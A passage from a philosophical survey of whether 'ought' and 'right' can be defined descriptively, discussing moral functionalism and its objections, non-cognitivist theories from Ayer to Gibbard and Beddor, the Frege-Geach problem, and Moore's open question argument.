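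This complaint is closely related to a charge that goes back to Moore. If "right" meant "produces the most happiness", then it should be as pointless to ask whether an act that produces the most happiness is right as to ask whether a right act is right. Yet the first question seems open. Jackson replied that one can sensibly doubt the result of a long addition, because one can doubt whether somebody did the addition correctly. Hatzimoysis gives this example:

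145 = 9 + 38 + 11 + 35 + 1 + 12 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 17

Few people can see that this is true without adding up the numbers, but it couldn't have been false. Similarly, getting from the description of an act to the word "right" takes the whole of mature common morality, and a competent speaker can doubt the result. The comparison also answers the complaint about misusing language. Someone who gets 144 has made a mistake but hasn't said anything meaningless, and the same could be true of the man who wants to harm his enemies.

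Hatzimoysis finds two differences between the equation and a definition of rightness. Both sides of the equation refer to numbers, but philosophers disagree about whether rightness is the same kind of thing as a descriptive property. The numerals on both sides also work in the same way, but philosophers disagree about whether "right" refers to anything at all. He is correct that the comparison doesn't support any particular definition. But Jackson needs only to show that a definition can be true even when people who understand both sides doubt it, and the comparison is enough to show that.

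Another difference is that everyone who doubts the sum knows how to remove the doubt, by adding the numbers again, and everyone who does so carefully gets 145. If moral reflection doesn't lead careful people to the same answer, the question whether an act is right may stay open for reasons that don't apply to arithmetic.

### Swapping "right" and "wrong"

Michael Smith raised another difficulty, the permutation problem, in *The Moral Problem* (1994). It is easiest to see with colours. We say that red things look red to normal people in daylight, and that red is more like orange than like green, and we say similar things about the other colours. If we replace all the colour words with variables, the first clause becomes "things that have x look to normal people in daylight as if they have x", which is just as true of yellow as of red. What remains may not be enough to distinguish one colour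 from another. Smith thought definitions of moral words might fail in the same way, because people explain these words so much in terms of one another.

The toy theory has this problem if its clauses are thin enough. Suppose that we drop clauses 1 and 2, keep the two internal clauses, and weaken the output clause:

- An act is right if and only if leaving it undone is wrong.
- No act is both right and wrong.
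- People's beliefs about which acts are right and which are wrong affect what they do.

Swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout turns the first clause into "An act is wrong if and only if leaving it undone is right". This is equivalent to the original, because not leaving an act undone is just doing it. The other two clauses mean the same as before. So if the theory is satisfied with rightness as x and wrongness as y, it is also satisfied with wrongness as x and rightness as y. Hurting someone for fun has wrongness, and wrongness can be x, so the definition implies that hurting someone for fun is right.

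Jackson and Pettit can reply to this because they insist on all three kinds of clause. If we swap the words in the original five clauses, we get the claims that repaying a loan on time is wrong, that hurting someone for fun is right, and that people who believe an act is wrong tend to do it. All of these are false, and any one of them would be enough to make the swap fail.

This reply works only if clauses like the first two belong to the meaning of "right" and "wrong". Hatzimoysis doubts that enough of them do. He argues that people with opposing moral systems can understand one another only if the clauses that define their moral words are limited to what all the systems have in common. He expects these clauses to be trivial, for example that the virtuous person does the right thing and that it is right to act as the virtuous person would. If the definition includes a more substantial claim,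 people who reject that claim are no longer talking about right and wrong.

Hatzimoysis is probably too pessimistic about how much people share. "Killing is typically wrong" isn't trivial, and it is hard to think of a moral system in which it is false. It also rules out swapping "right" and "wrong". Other pairs of words need their own clauses. "Wrong" and "bad" both apply to hurting someone for fun, and the clause "earthquakes are bad but not wrong" would distinguish them. A few dozen such clauses might rule out all the swaps. But because the clauses are so hedged, they don't settle most of the questions people argue about.

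### Clauses that many properties satisfy

Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson's definitions assume exactly one set of properties satisfies the clauses of common morality. Clauses weak enough to guarantee that some set of properties satisfies them may be weak enough that many sets do.

The toy theory illustrates this even with all five clauses. Suppose Bob has painted a bad picture and asks Ann what she thinks of it. None of the clauses is about tact or honesty. Now consider two candidates for the place of rightness:

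- x₁ is the property of being an act of repaying a loan on time, refraining from hurting someone for fun, or telling a painter the truth.
- x₂ is the same, except that it has "not telling a painter the truth" in place of "telling a painter the truth".

For each candidate, the matching y is the property of leaving such an act undone. Both pairs satisfy the input clauses, and they satisfy clause 3 because of how y is defined. They satisfy clause 4 provided that nobody, say, repays a loan by hurting someone for fun. Most people are fairly honest and fairly tactful, so clause 5 is about equally true of both pairs.

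According to Jackson and Pettit's formula, an act is right if it has *any* property that can occupy the place of rightness. So it is right for Ann to tell Bob the truth, because telling him has x₁, and also right for her not to tell him, because not telling him has x₂. By the matching definition of "wrong", both acts are also wrong. The two definitions together therefore violate the clause that no act is both right and wrong, even though each pair of properties satisfies it.

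One could add to the formula that only one pair of properties satisfies T:

An act a is right if and only if ∃x ∃y (a has x ∧ T(x, y) ∧ ∀u ∀v (T(u, v) → (u = x ∧ v = y)))

But then, because there are two pairs, no act is right, not even repaying a loan on time.

A more natural reply is that mature common morality will have many more than five clauses, some of them about painters. That may be so, but each new clause increases the risk that no properties satisfy all of them. Suppose, for instance, that under a strict output clause, anyone who believes an act is right must desire that it be done. If no belief about an act's properties guarantees that desire, then no property satisfies the clause, and nothing is right.

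Jackson and Pettit answer that properties need only come close enough to filling the roles. When physicists split the atom, people relaxed the requirement that nothing can split an atom, rather than concluding that there were no atoms. Similarly, J. L. Mackie argued in the first part of his 1977 book that nothing is right or wrong, because he thought the moral roles were very demanding. He then discussed moral questions in the second part. Jackson and Pettit think this makes sense only if he assumed that some properties come close enough to filling the roles.

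They also argue that moral words are too useful to be empty. People who live together need ways to settle conflicts between their interests. To help with this, moral words must pick out properties whose spread is good for the community, that people can reason about, and that people tend to promote when they believe an act has them. These requirements correspond to the three kinds of clause. The argument has some force, but Ross thought the word "ownership" was useful even though he denied that it named anything.

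Even if some properties come near enough, accepting near fits makes Williamson's objection harder to answer. More properties will qualify for the place of rightness if they have to satisfy only most of the clauses rather than all of them.

Another reply is to restrict which properties count. Lewis suggested that words tend to refer to properties that mark real similarities between things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says he is tempted to think something like this happens with moral words, but he doesn't commit himself to it. This restriction would exclude x₁ and x₂, which are artificial lists. It probably wouldn't decide between producing the most happiness and respecting everyone's rights, since neither looks like an arbitrary list.

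Perhaps the best option is to count an act as right only if it has x in *every* pair of properties that satisfies the theory (and there is at least one such pair). Repaying a loan on time is then right and hurting someone for fun is wrong, which is correct. Telling Bob the truth is neither definitely right nor definitely not right. Jackson and Pettit allow that there may be "a degree of indeterminacy" in morality, and this would be a way of expressing it. Ann, who is deciding what to say about the painting, may find it hard to believe that her question has no answer. But many theories of vague words share this problem, and it is much less serious than having to say that everything is right or that nothing is.

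### If moral opinion does not converge

All of this takes for granted that there would be a single mature common morality. Jackson admitted in 1998 that he was assuming what he hoped and believed, that moral opinion would converge. Robinson doubts it. Moral disagreement is widespread, and people often refuse to give up an opinion whatever general principles others appeal to, and go on acting on it when this is difficult. If two groups ended up with different theories, T₁ and T₂, the method would give two definitions of "right". (The thought experiment known as Moral Twin Earth involves two such groups.)

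Jackson and Pettit's optimistic reply is that people who write books and give talks on ethics must think they have some chance of convincing others. This is weak evidence that everyone will agree in the end, since a politician may give speeches in the hope of persuading just a few undecided voters. Their pessimistic reply accepts that several consistent theories may survive, and that people who hold different ones will sometimes mean different things by "right". Where the theories are similar enough, people will still really disagree, but some of their apparent disagreements will be only about words. Jackson and Pettit add that this isn't a special problem for them, because every theory of moral language has to allow that two speakers might mean different things by the same word, and that only investigation can tell us whether they do.

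Every theory must allow that people who seem to disagree may be using different concepts. But moral functionalism implies that this happens whenever people's moral theories remain different enough, and these are often cases in which the disagreement seems most real. Robinson imagines two people arguing about voluntary euthanasia. One says that her concept of what is right treats human life as sacrosanct, so euthanasia is always wrong. The other says that on his concept it is often right, because what matters is well-being and the freedom to decide for oneself. If their concepts differ, both could be saying something true, like people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound when no one hears it. But the argument about euthanasia continues after both have explained their concepts, whereas the one about the tree ends once people have said what they mean by "sound".

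Robinson's own view, ethical quasi-relativism, accepts both parts of this. The two people may have different moral concepts without either making an error of fact or misusing language, and there may be no neutral standpoint from which to decide between them. But he thinks that they still disagree, or at least "kind of" disagree, even though both of their claims could be true.

Jackson himself argues well that such disagreements are real. In a paper published in the same journal issue as Smith's, he discusses a doctor, Jane, who has three drugs. She knows that either drug A or drug C would cure her patient completely and that the other would kill him, and she gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the deadly one. Drug B would almost certainly cure him partially. In fact, drug A is the complete cure. Jackson thinks that Jane ought to give drug B, because it is immoral to take unjustified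 risks with people's lives. Others think that she ought to give drug A, although she can't know that it is the cure. Jackson finds it very hard to believe that the two sides are just using "ought" in different senses and have nothing to disagree about. He adds that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and their deontological opponents would not end their dispute by inventing separate words, "ought-c" and "ought-d", for what each side says.

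This fits the optimistic reply well, because if reflection would eventually favour one side, both sides are already arguing about the same property. The pessimistic reply is a poor fit because if consequentialists and deontologists would never converge, and each side's theory gives the meaning of its words, then "ought" already means "ought-c" for one side and "ought-d" for the other. They should then have nothing to argue about on the questions where the theories differ most.

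Smith once claimed to be analysing the moral concepts that everybody uses, but he now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. He relies instead on concepts that he argues are available to anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world, whether or not people use them. These concepts would give reflective people a common subject, but analysing them would no longer define "ought" as people ordinarily use it.

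Robinson can say that the two sides disagree, but he then has to explain what their disagreement is, since their claims can both be true. The obvious answer is that they disagree about what to do, like the two board members who stipulated different meanings for "should". But if this is enough for a moral disagreement, then people use the word "right" at least partly to take sides about how to act, and no set of clauses about properties will capture that part of its use.

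## The non-cognitivist view that "ought" expresses an attitude

Non-cognitivists think that people use moral words mainly to take sides about how to act. This would explain simply why nobody has found a description equivalent to "ought", because on their view the word doesn't describe anything. When Ann's friend says that she ought to repay Bob, he expresses an attitude in favour of her repaying Bob. If we describe his attitude, we aren't saying what Ann ought to do.

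Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* points out that you can express dislike of something by saying you dislike it or by booing. Someone who boos hasn't made a statement about himself, and it would be odd to reply "That's false." Non-cognitivists think moral remarks are more like booing than like saying you dislike something.

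The difference between expressing an attitude and reporting one matters when people disagree. Suppose "Ann ought to repay Bob" meant "I am in favour of Ann's repaying Bob". A friend could truly say this and Ann could truly deny it of herself, without the two disagreeing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes the same problem for two people arguing about lying. Non-cognitivists reply that the two attitudes conflict, even if no two statements do.

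### From Ayer to Blackburn

A. J. Ayer made the view famous in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that a sentence states something only if it is true or false by definition, or if observation could help to verify it. He thought "Lying is wrong" meets neither condition. He compared such sentences to writing "Lying!!", where the exclamation marks show, by convention, that the writer feels moral disapproval. Few philosophers still accept Ayer's test, but non-cognitivism doesn't depend on it.

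Charles Stevenson noticed that people make moral remarks more to influence one another than to inform. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), he offered "I disapprove of this; do so as well" as a rough model for "This is wrong." The first half describes the speaker, but the second is a command, which no description can replace. He also gave an example of disagreement without any false belief. Two people have decided to dine together, and one wants a restaurant with music while the other doesn't. Their dispute ends when they both want to go to the same place.

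R. M. Hare thought that moral judgments were universal prescriptions. If you tell Ann that she ought to repay Bob, you are also prescribing repayment for anyone in a relevantly similar position, including yourself. This explains supervenience without any theory about how two kinds of property are related. If Carol and her situation are exactly like Ann and hers in every descriptive respect, someone who tells Ann to pay but tells Carol that she needn't is inconsistent in what he prescribes.

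Simon Blackburn's version, quasi-realism, is an attempt to justify treating moral judgments as if they were ordinary beliefs. People say, for example, "It is true that Ann ought to repay Bob." A non-cognitivist can accept this by adopting a minimal theory of truth, on which calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it. The remark then expresses the same attitude as "Ann ought to repay Bob." Non-cognitivists can treat "believes" and "knows" in a similar way, but then it becomes hard to say what they and their opponents disagree about. The usual answer is that they disagree about what state of mind a person is in when she accepts a moral sentence.

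### Gibbard's worlds and plans

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Allan Gibbard argues that to think Ann ought to repay Bob is, roughly, to plan to repay him if one is ever in exactly Ann's situation.

Philosophers often represent an ordinary belief by the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. Believing that Bob lent Ann the money rules out every world in which he gave it to her. Gibbard represents the content of a judgment as a set of pairs, each consisting of a possible world and a complete plan, which settles what to do in every possible situation. Nobody has a complete plan, just as nobody has an opinion about every fact, but a person's judgments rule out some of the pairs.

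An example with two worlds and two plans shows how this works. In world L the money was a loan, and in world G it was a gift. Plan R is to repay loans and keep gifts, and plan K is to keep the money in either case. The table shows what each plan requires a person in Ann's position to do.

| | Plan R | Plan K |
|---|---|---|
| World L (loan) | repay | keep |
| World G (gift) | keep | keep |

Three sentences then have these contents:

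- "The money was a loan" = {(L, R), (L, K)}
- "People ought to repay loans" = {(L, R), (G, R)}
- "Ann ought to repay Bob" = {(L, R)}

The first is the top row, because it is a claim about the facts and fits either plan. The second is the left-hand column, because it fits only one plan, whatever the facts are. Only the pair (L, R) fits both, so anyone who accepts both is committed to the third. These two plans leave no way to think that Ann ought to repay a gift, but adding a plan to return gifts as well would allow for this.

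The table also shows why, on this view, "ought" has no descriptive equivalent. A descriptive sentence distinguishes between worlds but not between plans, so its content always consists of whole rows, but "Ann ought to repay Bob" picks out a single cell. Ann and her friend can agree on every fact, including that the money was a loan, while he is left with (L, R) and she with (L, K).

Supervenience also follows, because a plan has to specify what to do according to the descriptive facts of a person's situation, and these are the same for Ann and Carol.

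However, a moral realist could use the same table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* notes that the pairs could represent the beliefs of someone who thinks there are moral properties but isn't sure which acts have them. For her, R and K would be two hypotheses about what is right. The table is non-cognitivist only if ruling out a column is a matter of rejecting a plan rather than forming a belief, and the formalism doesn't settle which it is.

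### What the account reduces

Gibbard's account does reduce claims about what people think ought to be done. It replaces "The friend thinks that Ann ought to repay Bob" with "The friend plans to repay if he is in Ann's situation", which contains no "ought". The same kind of replacement would also remove the normative words from the anthropologist's notes and from Bicchieri's definition of a social norm. If the account is right, a historian could describe a village's moral opinions in terms of plans and feelings.

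But the friend's sentence, "Ann ought to repay Bob", doesn't mean that he plans anything. He could have this plan even if it were false that Ann ought to pay. Ann could also read a complete list of everybody's plans and still have to decide what to do. This resembles Hart's account of rules, which described the villager's attitude but did not translate his "ought".

This lets non-cognitivists easily explain the connection between "ought" and action, which caused trouble for definitions in terms of resentment, but it may make the connection too close. Ann might agree that she ought to repay Bob and plan to keep the money anyway. Hare would say that some people like this are using "ought" in inverted commas, to allude to what others think they ought to do. That is probably true of some, but others seem to mean it and feel bad about it. A non-cognitivist can say that Ann is in two minds, with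 one plan that she accepts on reflection and another that she will act on. This is plausible, but it means that accepting an "ought" can't just be planning in the everyday sense.

### The argument about your little brother

In 1965 Peter Geach published what became the best-known objection to non-cognitivism, based on a point of Gottlob Frege's. Consider this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
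3. Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument "Lying is wrong, and if lying is wrong then P, so P" is obviously valid. But if the meaning of "lying is wrong" is the disapproval it expresses, those words seem to mean different things in the two premises. Someone who asserts the second premise needn't disapprove of lying, because she only says what follows if it is wrong. The argument would then be invalid, like "Bob is at the bank, and if Bob is at the bank his feet are wet, so his feet are wet", where "bank" means a place that holds money in the first premise and the side of a river in the second.

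As Hare pointed out, logical relations don't seem to require descriptions. "If it is raining, take an umbrella" and "It is raining" support "Take an umbrella", although nobody would call a command true. This is a good reason to think non-cognitivists could have a logic, but they still have to provide one.

Blackburn proposed in 1984 that the second premise expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. The speaker approves of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of getting your brother to lie. If she disapproves of lying but not of getting her brother to lie, she has what Blackburn calls a "fractured sensibility". Critics reply that this is a fault in her, but not a contradiction. Similarly, there is something wrong with a person who says "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is", yet most philosophers think both halves of that sentence could be true.

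Gibbard's method deals with the argument more directly. If we treat "wrong" as "forbidden by the plan", the first premise rules out every plan that permits lying. The second rules out every plan that forbids lying but permits getting your little brother to lie. All the remaining plans forbid getting him to lie, which is the conclusion. In both premises, the content of "lying is wrong" is the set of pairs whose plan forbids lying, whether or not the speaker accepts that lying is wrong.

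Some non-cognitivists hope that a minimal theory of truth is enough to explain how moral sentences work inside longer ones. On this theory, "Lying is wrong" is true if and only if lying is wrong, so perhaps we can embed it like any other sentence. An example from James Dreier suggests otherwise. In it, people greet Bob by saying "Hiyo, Bob!" and then start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence is grammatical, and we know what it is for, but we still don't know what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means.

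Hybrid theories use beliefs to explain why moral arguments are valid. On Michael Ridge's early version, someone who says that lying is wrong expresses disapproval of acts with some property F, and a belief that lying has F. The second premise expresses the same disapproval and a belief that if lying has F, so does getting your brother to lie. The beliefs then support the conclusion in the ordinary way. But F depends on what the speaker disapproves of, so it could change if her attitudes changed halfway through the argument. Her listeners may also not know which property she has in mind.

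### Three ways to say "not"

Negation causes a more specific problem, which Nicholas Unwin raised in 1999. We can insert "not" into "Bob thinks that lying is wrong" in three places:

- Bob does **not** think that lying is wrong.
- Bob thinks that **not** lying is wrong.
- Bob thinks that lying is **not** wrong.

"Bob does not think that lying is wrong" could be true because Bob has never considered the question. "Bob thinks that not lying is wrong" means that he thinks people must lie, and "Bob thinks that lying is not wrong" means that he thinks they may. If we replace "thinks that lying is wrong" with "disapproves of lying", "not" can go in only two places, giving "Bob does not disapprove of lying" and "Bob disapproves of not lying". Neither describes a person who thinks that lying is permissible.

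If the non-cognitivist says that this person *tolerates* lying, they have to explain why tolerating lying is inconsistent with disapproving of it. When one person believes that it is snowing and another believes that it isn't, they have the same attitude towards contradictory claims, whereas disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards the same thing. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept without explanation that many pairs of attitudes are incompatible, which critics regard as assuming what they were supposed to explain.

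Mark Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) adds structure to the attitude. "Bob thinks that lying is wrong" becomes "Bob is for blaming people for lying", which has three places for a "not" instead of two. The added place allows Bob to be for *not* blaming people for lying, which conflicts with being for blaming them in the same way that believing it is not snowing conflicts with believing it is. But many sentences mix moral and non-moral parts, so Schroeder has to treat ordinary beliefs the same way. Believing that it is snowing becomes, roughly, being for proceeding as if it is snowing. This is an odd result for a theory that began by contrasting moral judgments with beliefs, and Schroeder is pessimistic about extending the treatment to tense and to words like "all" and "some".

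Gibbard can represent the missing state of mind by including plans that permit both lying and not lying. Someone who thinks lying is permissible has ruled out all the plans that forbid it, while someone with no opinion has ruled out none of them. Critics ask what it is, psychologically, to rule out a plan without adopting the opposite one. Dreier suggests that non-cognitivists need to distinguish indifference from indecision. The two do seem different, because if you are indifferent between two restaurants you can toss a coin, but if you are undecided you still have something to work out.

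### Beddor's combination

Beddor (2022), in *Noncognitivism Without Expressivism*, argues that non-cognitivists face these problems because they conflate a psychological claim, that moral beliefs are desire-like states, with a linguistic claim, that the meaning of a moral sentence is the state it expresses. He keeps the first claim and rejects the second.

He uses Angelika Kratzer's semantic theory, on which "ought" always has the same basic meaning. "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in all the best of the relevant possible worlds, and the context determines how those worlds are ranked. In "Hospital visitors ought to leave by 8pm", the ranking comes from the hospital's rules. Moral sentences then have ordinary truth conditions, so the argument about your little brother is valid for the ordinary reason.

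Beddor's account is non-cognitivist in how it treats reports of moral belief, where the believer's own desires rank the possible worlds. On this proposal, "Bob believes that Ann ought to repay him" is true if, in every situation that Bob's factual beliefs leave open, Ann repays him in the nearby worlds that best satisfy what Bob wants for its own sake.

For Beddor, Bob's moral beliefs depend on the desires he has, not the ones he thinks he has. Beddor imagines a woman who cares only about promoting wellbeing, but whose psychoanalyst has convinced her that she cares only about possessions. On her way home she sees a child drowning in a pond, and saving the child would ruin her clothes. If moral beliefs were beliefs about one's desires, she would believe she ought to let the child drown. On Beddor's account, she believes she ought to save the child, which is what her desires will lead her to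 do.

He also has an answer to the negation problem. Suppose Dev thinks that people ought to give to charity if giving relieves suffering, and that giving is otherwise optional. He doesn't know whether it relieves suffering, so giving ranks best in some of the situations he considers possible but not in others. He therefore believes neither that people ought to give nor that it is not the case that they ought to. Cara, who doesn't care whether people give whatever the facts are, believes that it is not the case that they ought to.

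This works for Dev because he is missing a fact. Once he knows everything relevant about charity, his desires either rank giving above every alternative or don't, so Beddor's account implies that he has made up his mind. But people can know all the relevant facts and still wonder what they ought to do, which is something non-cognitivists set out to explain. Perhaps unsettled desires can leave the ranking incomplete, but Beddor would have to add this to the theory.

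The proposal also reopens the question of whether "ought" sentences have a descriptive equivalent. Beddor suggests, as one option, that the moral ranking comes from the desires that everyone in the conversation will share once the speaker has finished. "Ann ought to repay Bob" would then mean roughly that everyone present, after hearing this, will be in a desire-like state that favours her repaying him. Since that is a description, one could accept a non-cognitivist psychology and still reduce the sentence. But the description is a bad equivalent, because if the friend says the sentence to Ann and she remains unmoved, what he said is false on this reading. Ann could therefore refute any moral criticism by not caring about it.

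Beddor doesn't commit himself to this option. On a simpler option, the speaker's desires supply the ranking, and Ann could say "What you say is perfectly true, but I disagree." This sounds strange, though Beddor cites some evidence that people separate disagreement from error. Joshua Knobe and Justin Khoo gave participants stories in which two speakers made opposite moral claims. Participants mostly agreed that the speakers disagreed, but were noticeably less willing to say that at least one of them must be incorrect, especially when the speakers came from different cultures or planets. This result helps explain how people can disagree without either being mistaken, but it isn't evidence that Ann would call her friend's remark true.

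### Telling disapproval from dislike

All these theories need an account of which attitude a moral judgment involves. A sports fan who boos her own team for playing badly has a negative attitude towards it, but Björnsson and McPherson point out in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists* that she needn't disagree with someone who thinks the team is morally beyond reproach. The obvious answer is that she doesn't *morally* disapprove of the team, but if Alston is right about indignation, we can't explain what moral disapproval is without using a moral word.

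Gibbard identifies the attitude by guilt and resentment. To think that Ann acted wrongly is to plan to resent her, and to feel guilty if one is in her position, considering the matter impartially. This resembles Mill's account of "wrong", except that Gibbard explains the "ought" in it as a plan. It also distinguishes moral judgment from the attitude of the fan, who may be annoyed with her team but doesn't plan for the players to feel guilty.

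Planning to resent someone, however, isn't quite enough for thinking that he has done wrong. You might plan to resent an innocent man because you learned that this would have excellent consequences, without thinking he did anything wrong. One could add that the plan must rest on the right kind of reason, but "right" would then need a descriptive explanation too.

The account also seems to exclude too much. David Merli imagines a society whose word "wrong" works like ours in criticism and deliberation, and applies to much the same acts, but is associated with contempt and shame instead of resentment and guilt. Most people would translate the word as "wrong" and think that we could have moral disagreements with its speakers. We might therefore broaden the attitude to a plan to impose some kind of sanction. But the members of another society could plan only to prevent the acts they call wrong,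 and never to punish or reproach anyone. Broadening the description enough to include everybody who seems to make moral judgments makes it harder to exclude the sports fan.

Björnsson and McPherson conclude that people can disagree morally without sharing a single type of attitude. They propose that typical judgments of wrongness involve a complex state whose parts work together, and that this explains why we count unusual cases as moral too. This is probably the best approach for a non-cognitivist, although it gives up the idea that "wrong" expresses one particular feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that cognitivists similarly have to say what makes a belief a moral one. A cognitivist who thinks moral concepts are indefinable can answer that the belief is about wrongness, but a non-cognitivist who wants to describe moral thought in purely descriptive terms can't give that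 answer.

The problem is less serious for the "ought" that concerns what to do, all things considered, because planning is easier to describe without moral words than moral disapproval is. Blackburn sometimes suggests that what to do is the question that matters, but Björnsson and McPherson reply that this changes the subject, because someone can think an act wrong and still wonder whether to do it.

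### What the learner would need

On this view, someone with only descriptive words could learn much about "ought" without being able to use it as other speakers do. She could learn which acts they apply it to, at least if those acts have a pattern she can follow (John McDowell argues against non-cognitivism that they may not). She could also learn from Gibbard's table which inferences are valid. But to judge for herself that Ann ought to repay Bob, she would need a plan or some similar attitude as well as the facts.

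Two thought experiments support this view. In Hare's example, missionaries meet cannibals who use a word to commend things, as we use "good", but apply it to violent and cruel acts. Hare thought the missionaries should translate it as "good" and conclude that the cannibals have terrible values. Björnsson and McPherson describe the reverse case, in which people label much the same acts that we call wrong, but only out of curiosity, and have never been moved by the label. It is much less clear that these people think the acts are wrong. So applying a word to the same acts as we do seems neither necessary nor sufficient for having the concept.

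The learner may already have the attitude she needs. If she makes plans and wants other people to act in some ways and not others, she may lack only a word for expressing this, which she could learn by noticing how people use it to advise and criticise one another. If she has no plans or preferences, more facts won't help her.

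## The view that "ought" cannot be defined, and whether it still names a natural property

Non-cognitivists think that "ought" has no descriptive definition because people don't use it to describe anything. Other philosophers accept that "Ann ought to repay Bob" states a fact, but think that "ought" can't be defined because the concept is too basic to break down into others. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, called it "too elementary to admit of any formal definition". Even if he was right, "ought" might still name a natural property. Water is H2O although "water" doesn't mean "H2O", and some naturalists think that what one ought to do could likewise turn out to be a natural property, such as producing the most happiness.

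### Moore's open question argument

The most famous argument against defining moral words is in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). It concerns "good", which Moore thought all of ethics depends on. For Moore, to define a word is to list the parts of the thing it names and say how they fit together. We can define "horse" by listing four legs, a head, a heart, a liver and so on. Yellow has no parts, so we can't explain it this way to somebody who has never seen it. Moore thought the same was true of goodness.

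If "good" meant "pleasant", then asking whether what is pleasant is good would be like asking whether what is pleasant is pleasant. But people who understand both words can wonder whether every pleasure is good. Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, sets out the argument in four steps, where N is any description in natural terms:

1. Whatever N is, "Is N good?" is an open question, which means that someone who understands the words can doubt that the answer is yes.
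2. If "Is N good?" is open, N does not define "good".
3. If N does not define "good", the two expressions do not name the same property.
4. Therefore "good" does not name a natural property.

The same argument applies to "ought", since one can sensibly ask, "People will resent Ann if she keeps the money, but ought she to repay it?" Moore used the argument against the view, which he attributed to Bentham, that "right" means "conducive to the general happiness". He also used it against definitions that mention something beyond nature. "Approved of by God" would fail as a definition of "good" for the same reason that "pleasant" does.

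Moore did not object to the claim that everything good is also pleasant. He thought his opponents had misunderstood the word "is". "Snow is white" means that snow has a certain colour, not that snow and whiteness are the same thing, and "Pleasure is good" might be true in the same way.

Step 1 covers every possible definition, including those nobody has thought of. Anyone who believes she has found the right definition will therefore reject step 1, and William Frankena complained in 1939 that arguments like Moore's assume what they are supposed to prove. One can also treat step 1 as a generalisation from experience. Competent speakers have been able to doubt every definition philosophers have proposed so far, which is some reason to expect they will be able to doubt the next one.

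Step 2 is weaker, because a correct definition may not be obvious to people who understand the word. Jackson's comparison with a long sum illustrates this, and grammar provides a closer parallel. English speakers say "a lovely little old lamp" and not "an old little lovely lamp", so they seem to follow a rule about adjective order. Most couldn't state the rule, and they might well doubt it if a linguist stated it. If knowing what "good" means is a skill of this kind, a person could doubt a correct statement of the rule she follows in using the word. So a question can seem open even when the two expressions have the same meaning.

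The fact that proposed definitions of "good" and "ought" remain open to doubt is still evidence against them. Someone who doubts a linguist's rule can test it on fifty phrases and will probably come to accept it. When philosophers test a definition of "good" or "ought" on many cases, they usually find more reasons to doubt it. After a century of this, it is hard to believe that they are all failing to notice something they already know.

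The case of water shows that step 3 is false as a general principle. So Moore's argument gives some support to the view that "ought" has no descriptive definition, but almost none to the view that it doesn't name a natural property.

It also wouldn't be unusual for a word to have no definition. Laskowski (2020), in *Resisting Reductive Realism*, points out that several well-established theories allow for concepts that nobody can fully analyse. A concept might be a store of features that often occur together, none of them necessary, or it might have no internal structure. "Ought" may be indefinable in the same way as "dog", and nobody concludes that dogs are outside nature because "dog" is hard to define.

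### Whether normative facts are too different from natural ones

Gibbard thinks that Moore was right about concepts. We can define many normative words by means of others. We can explain "wrong" by saying when people ought to feel guilt and resentment, and "ought" by saying what there is most reason to do. But on his view, such definitions always use other words that involve an "ought" of some kind, and none can be given entirely in words that don't. Mill's and Anderson's definitions fit this pattern. Gibbard thinks that the concept of what one ought to do is special, but that the property it picks out is still a natural one.

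Derek Parfit thought that "ought" could not name a natural property. In *On What Matters* (2011), he compared naturalism to the claims that rivers are sonnets and that heat is a shade of blue. Nobody needs to investigate these claims, because they couldn't be true. David Enoch similarly writes that normative facts are "just too different" from natural ones to be among them. For example, the fact that Ann ought to repay Bob seems to be quite a different sort of thing from the fact that repaying him would make people happier.

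Impressions of this kind have been wrong before. It may once have seemed equally absurd that heat is the motion of tiny particles. Parfit replied that the ordinary idea of heat has a gap in it. People meant by "heat" whatever property melts solids, boils water and so on, and physicists discovered which property that was. He thought that the idea of what we ought to do has no gap for a discovery to fill. Jackson disagrees, since he defines right acts as those with whatever property fills a certain role, which leaves such a gap.

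Enoch also argues against reductions that nobody has proposed yet. He says any reduction must be true either because of what the words mean or as a discovery. If it is true because of meaning, the impression that normative and natural facts are too different counts against it. If it is a discovery, it faces the problem of Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment about two communities that apply moral words to different things. Laskowski replies that Enoch doesn't explain why the impression should count against a definition, and that arguments of the Twin Earth kind can't show that *no* such discovery is possible. Laskowski's reply seems right, although someone with a strong impression that the two kinds of fact differ will not feel much need for a further argument.

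Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie in the first part of his book, accept that the concept of a moral requirement is irreducible but deny that any moral requirements exist.

Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, tries to support non-naturalism with a formal argument from what people ordinarily mean by "ought". In simplified form:

1. One can state any natural fact in the language of psychology and the natural sciences.
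2. Whatever one can state in that language, one can state in descriptive language.
3. Any fact that one can state in descriptive language is a descriptive fact.
4. If the moral "ought" has its ordinary meaning, facts about what people morally ought to do are not descriptive facts.
5. Therefore, if the moral "ought" has its ordinary meaning, those facts are not natural facts.

Steps 1 and 3 follow from how Tisthammer defines "natural" and "descriptive", and step 2 is hard to deny once he stipulates that psychology deals only with descriptive facts. Together the three steps imply that every natural fact is descriptive. This is a problem for naturalists like Nicholas Sturgeon, who doubts that a naturalist must be able to describe moral facts in entirely non-moral terms. One might object that there could be more natural properties than any language has words for. Tisthammer answers that he means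 a type of language. He compares this to the real numbers, which all consist of digits and a decimal point even though nobody could write most of them out.

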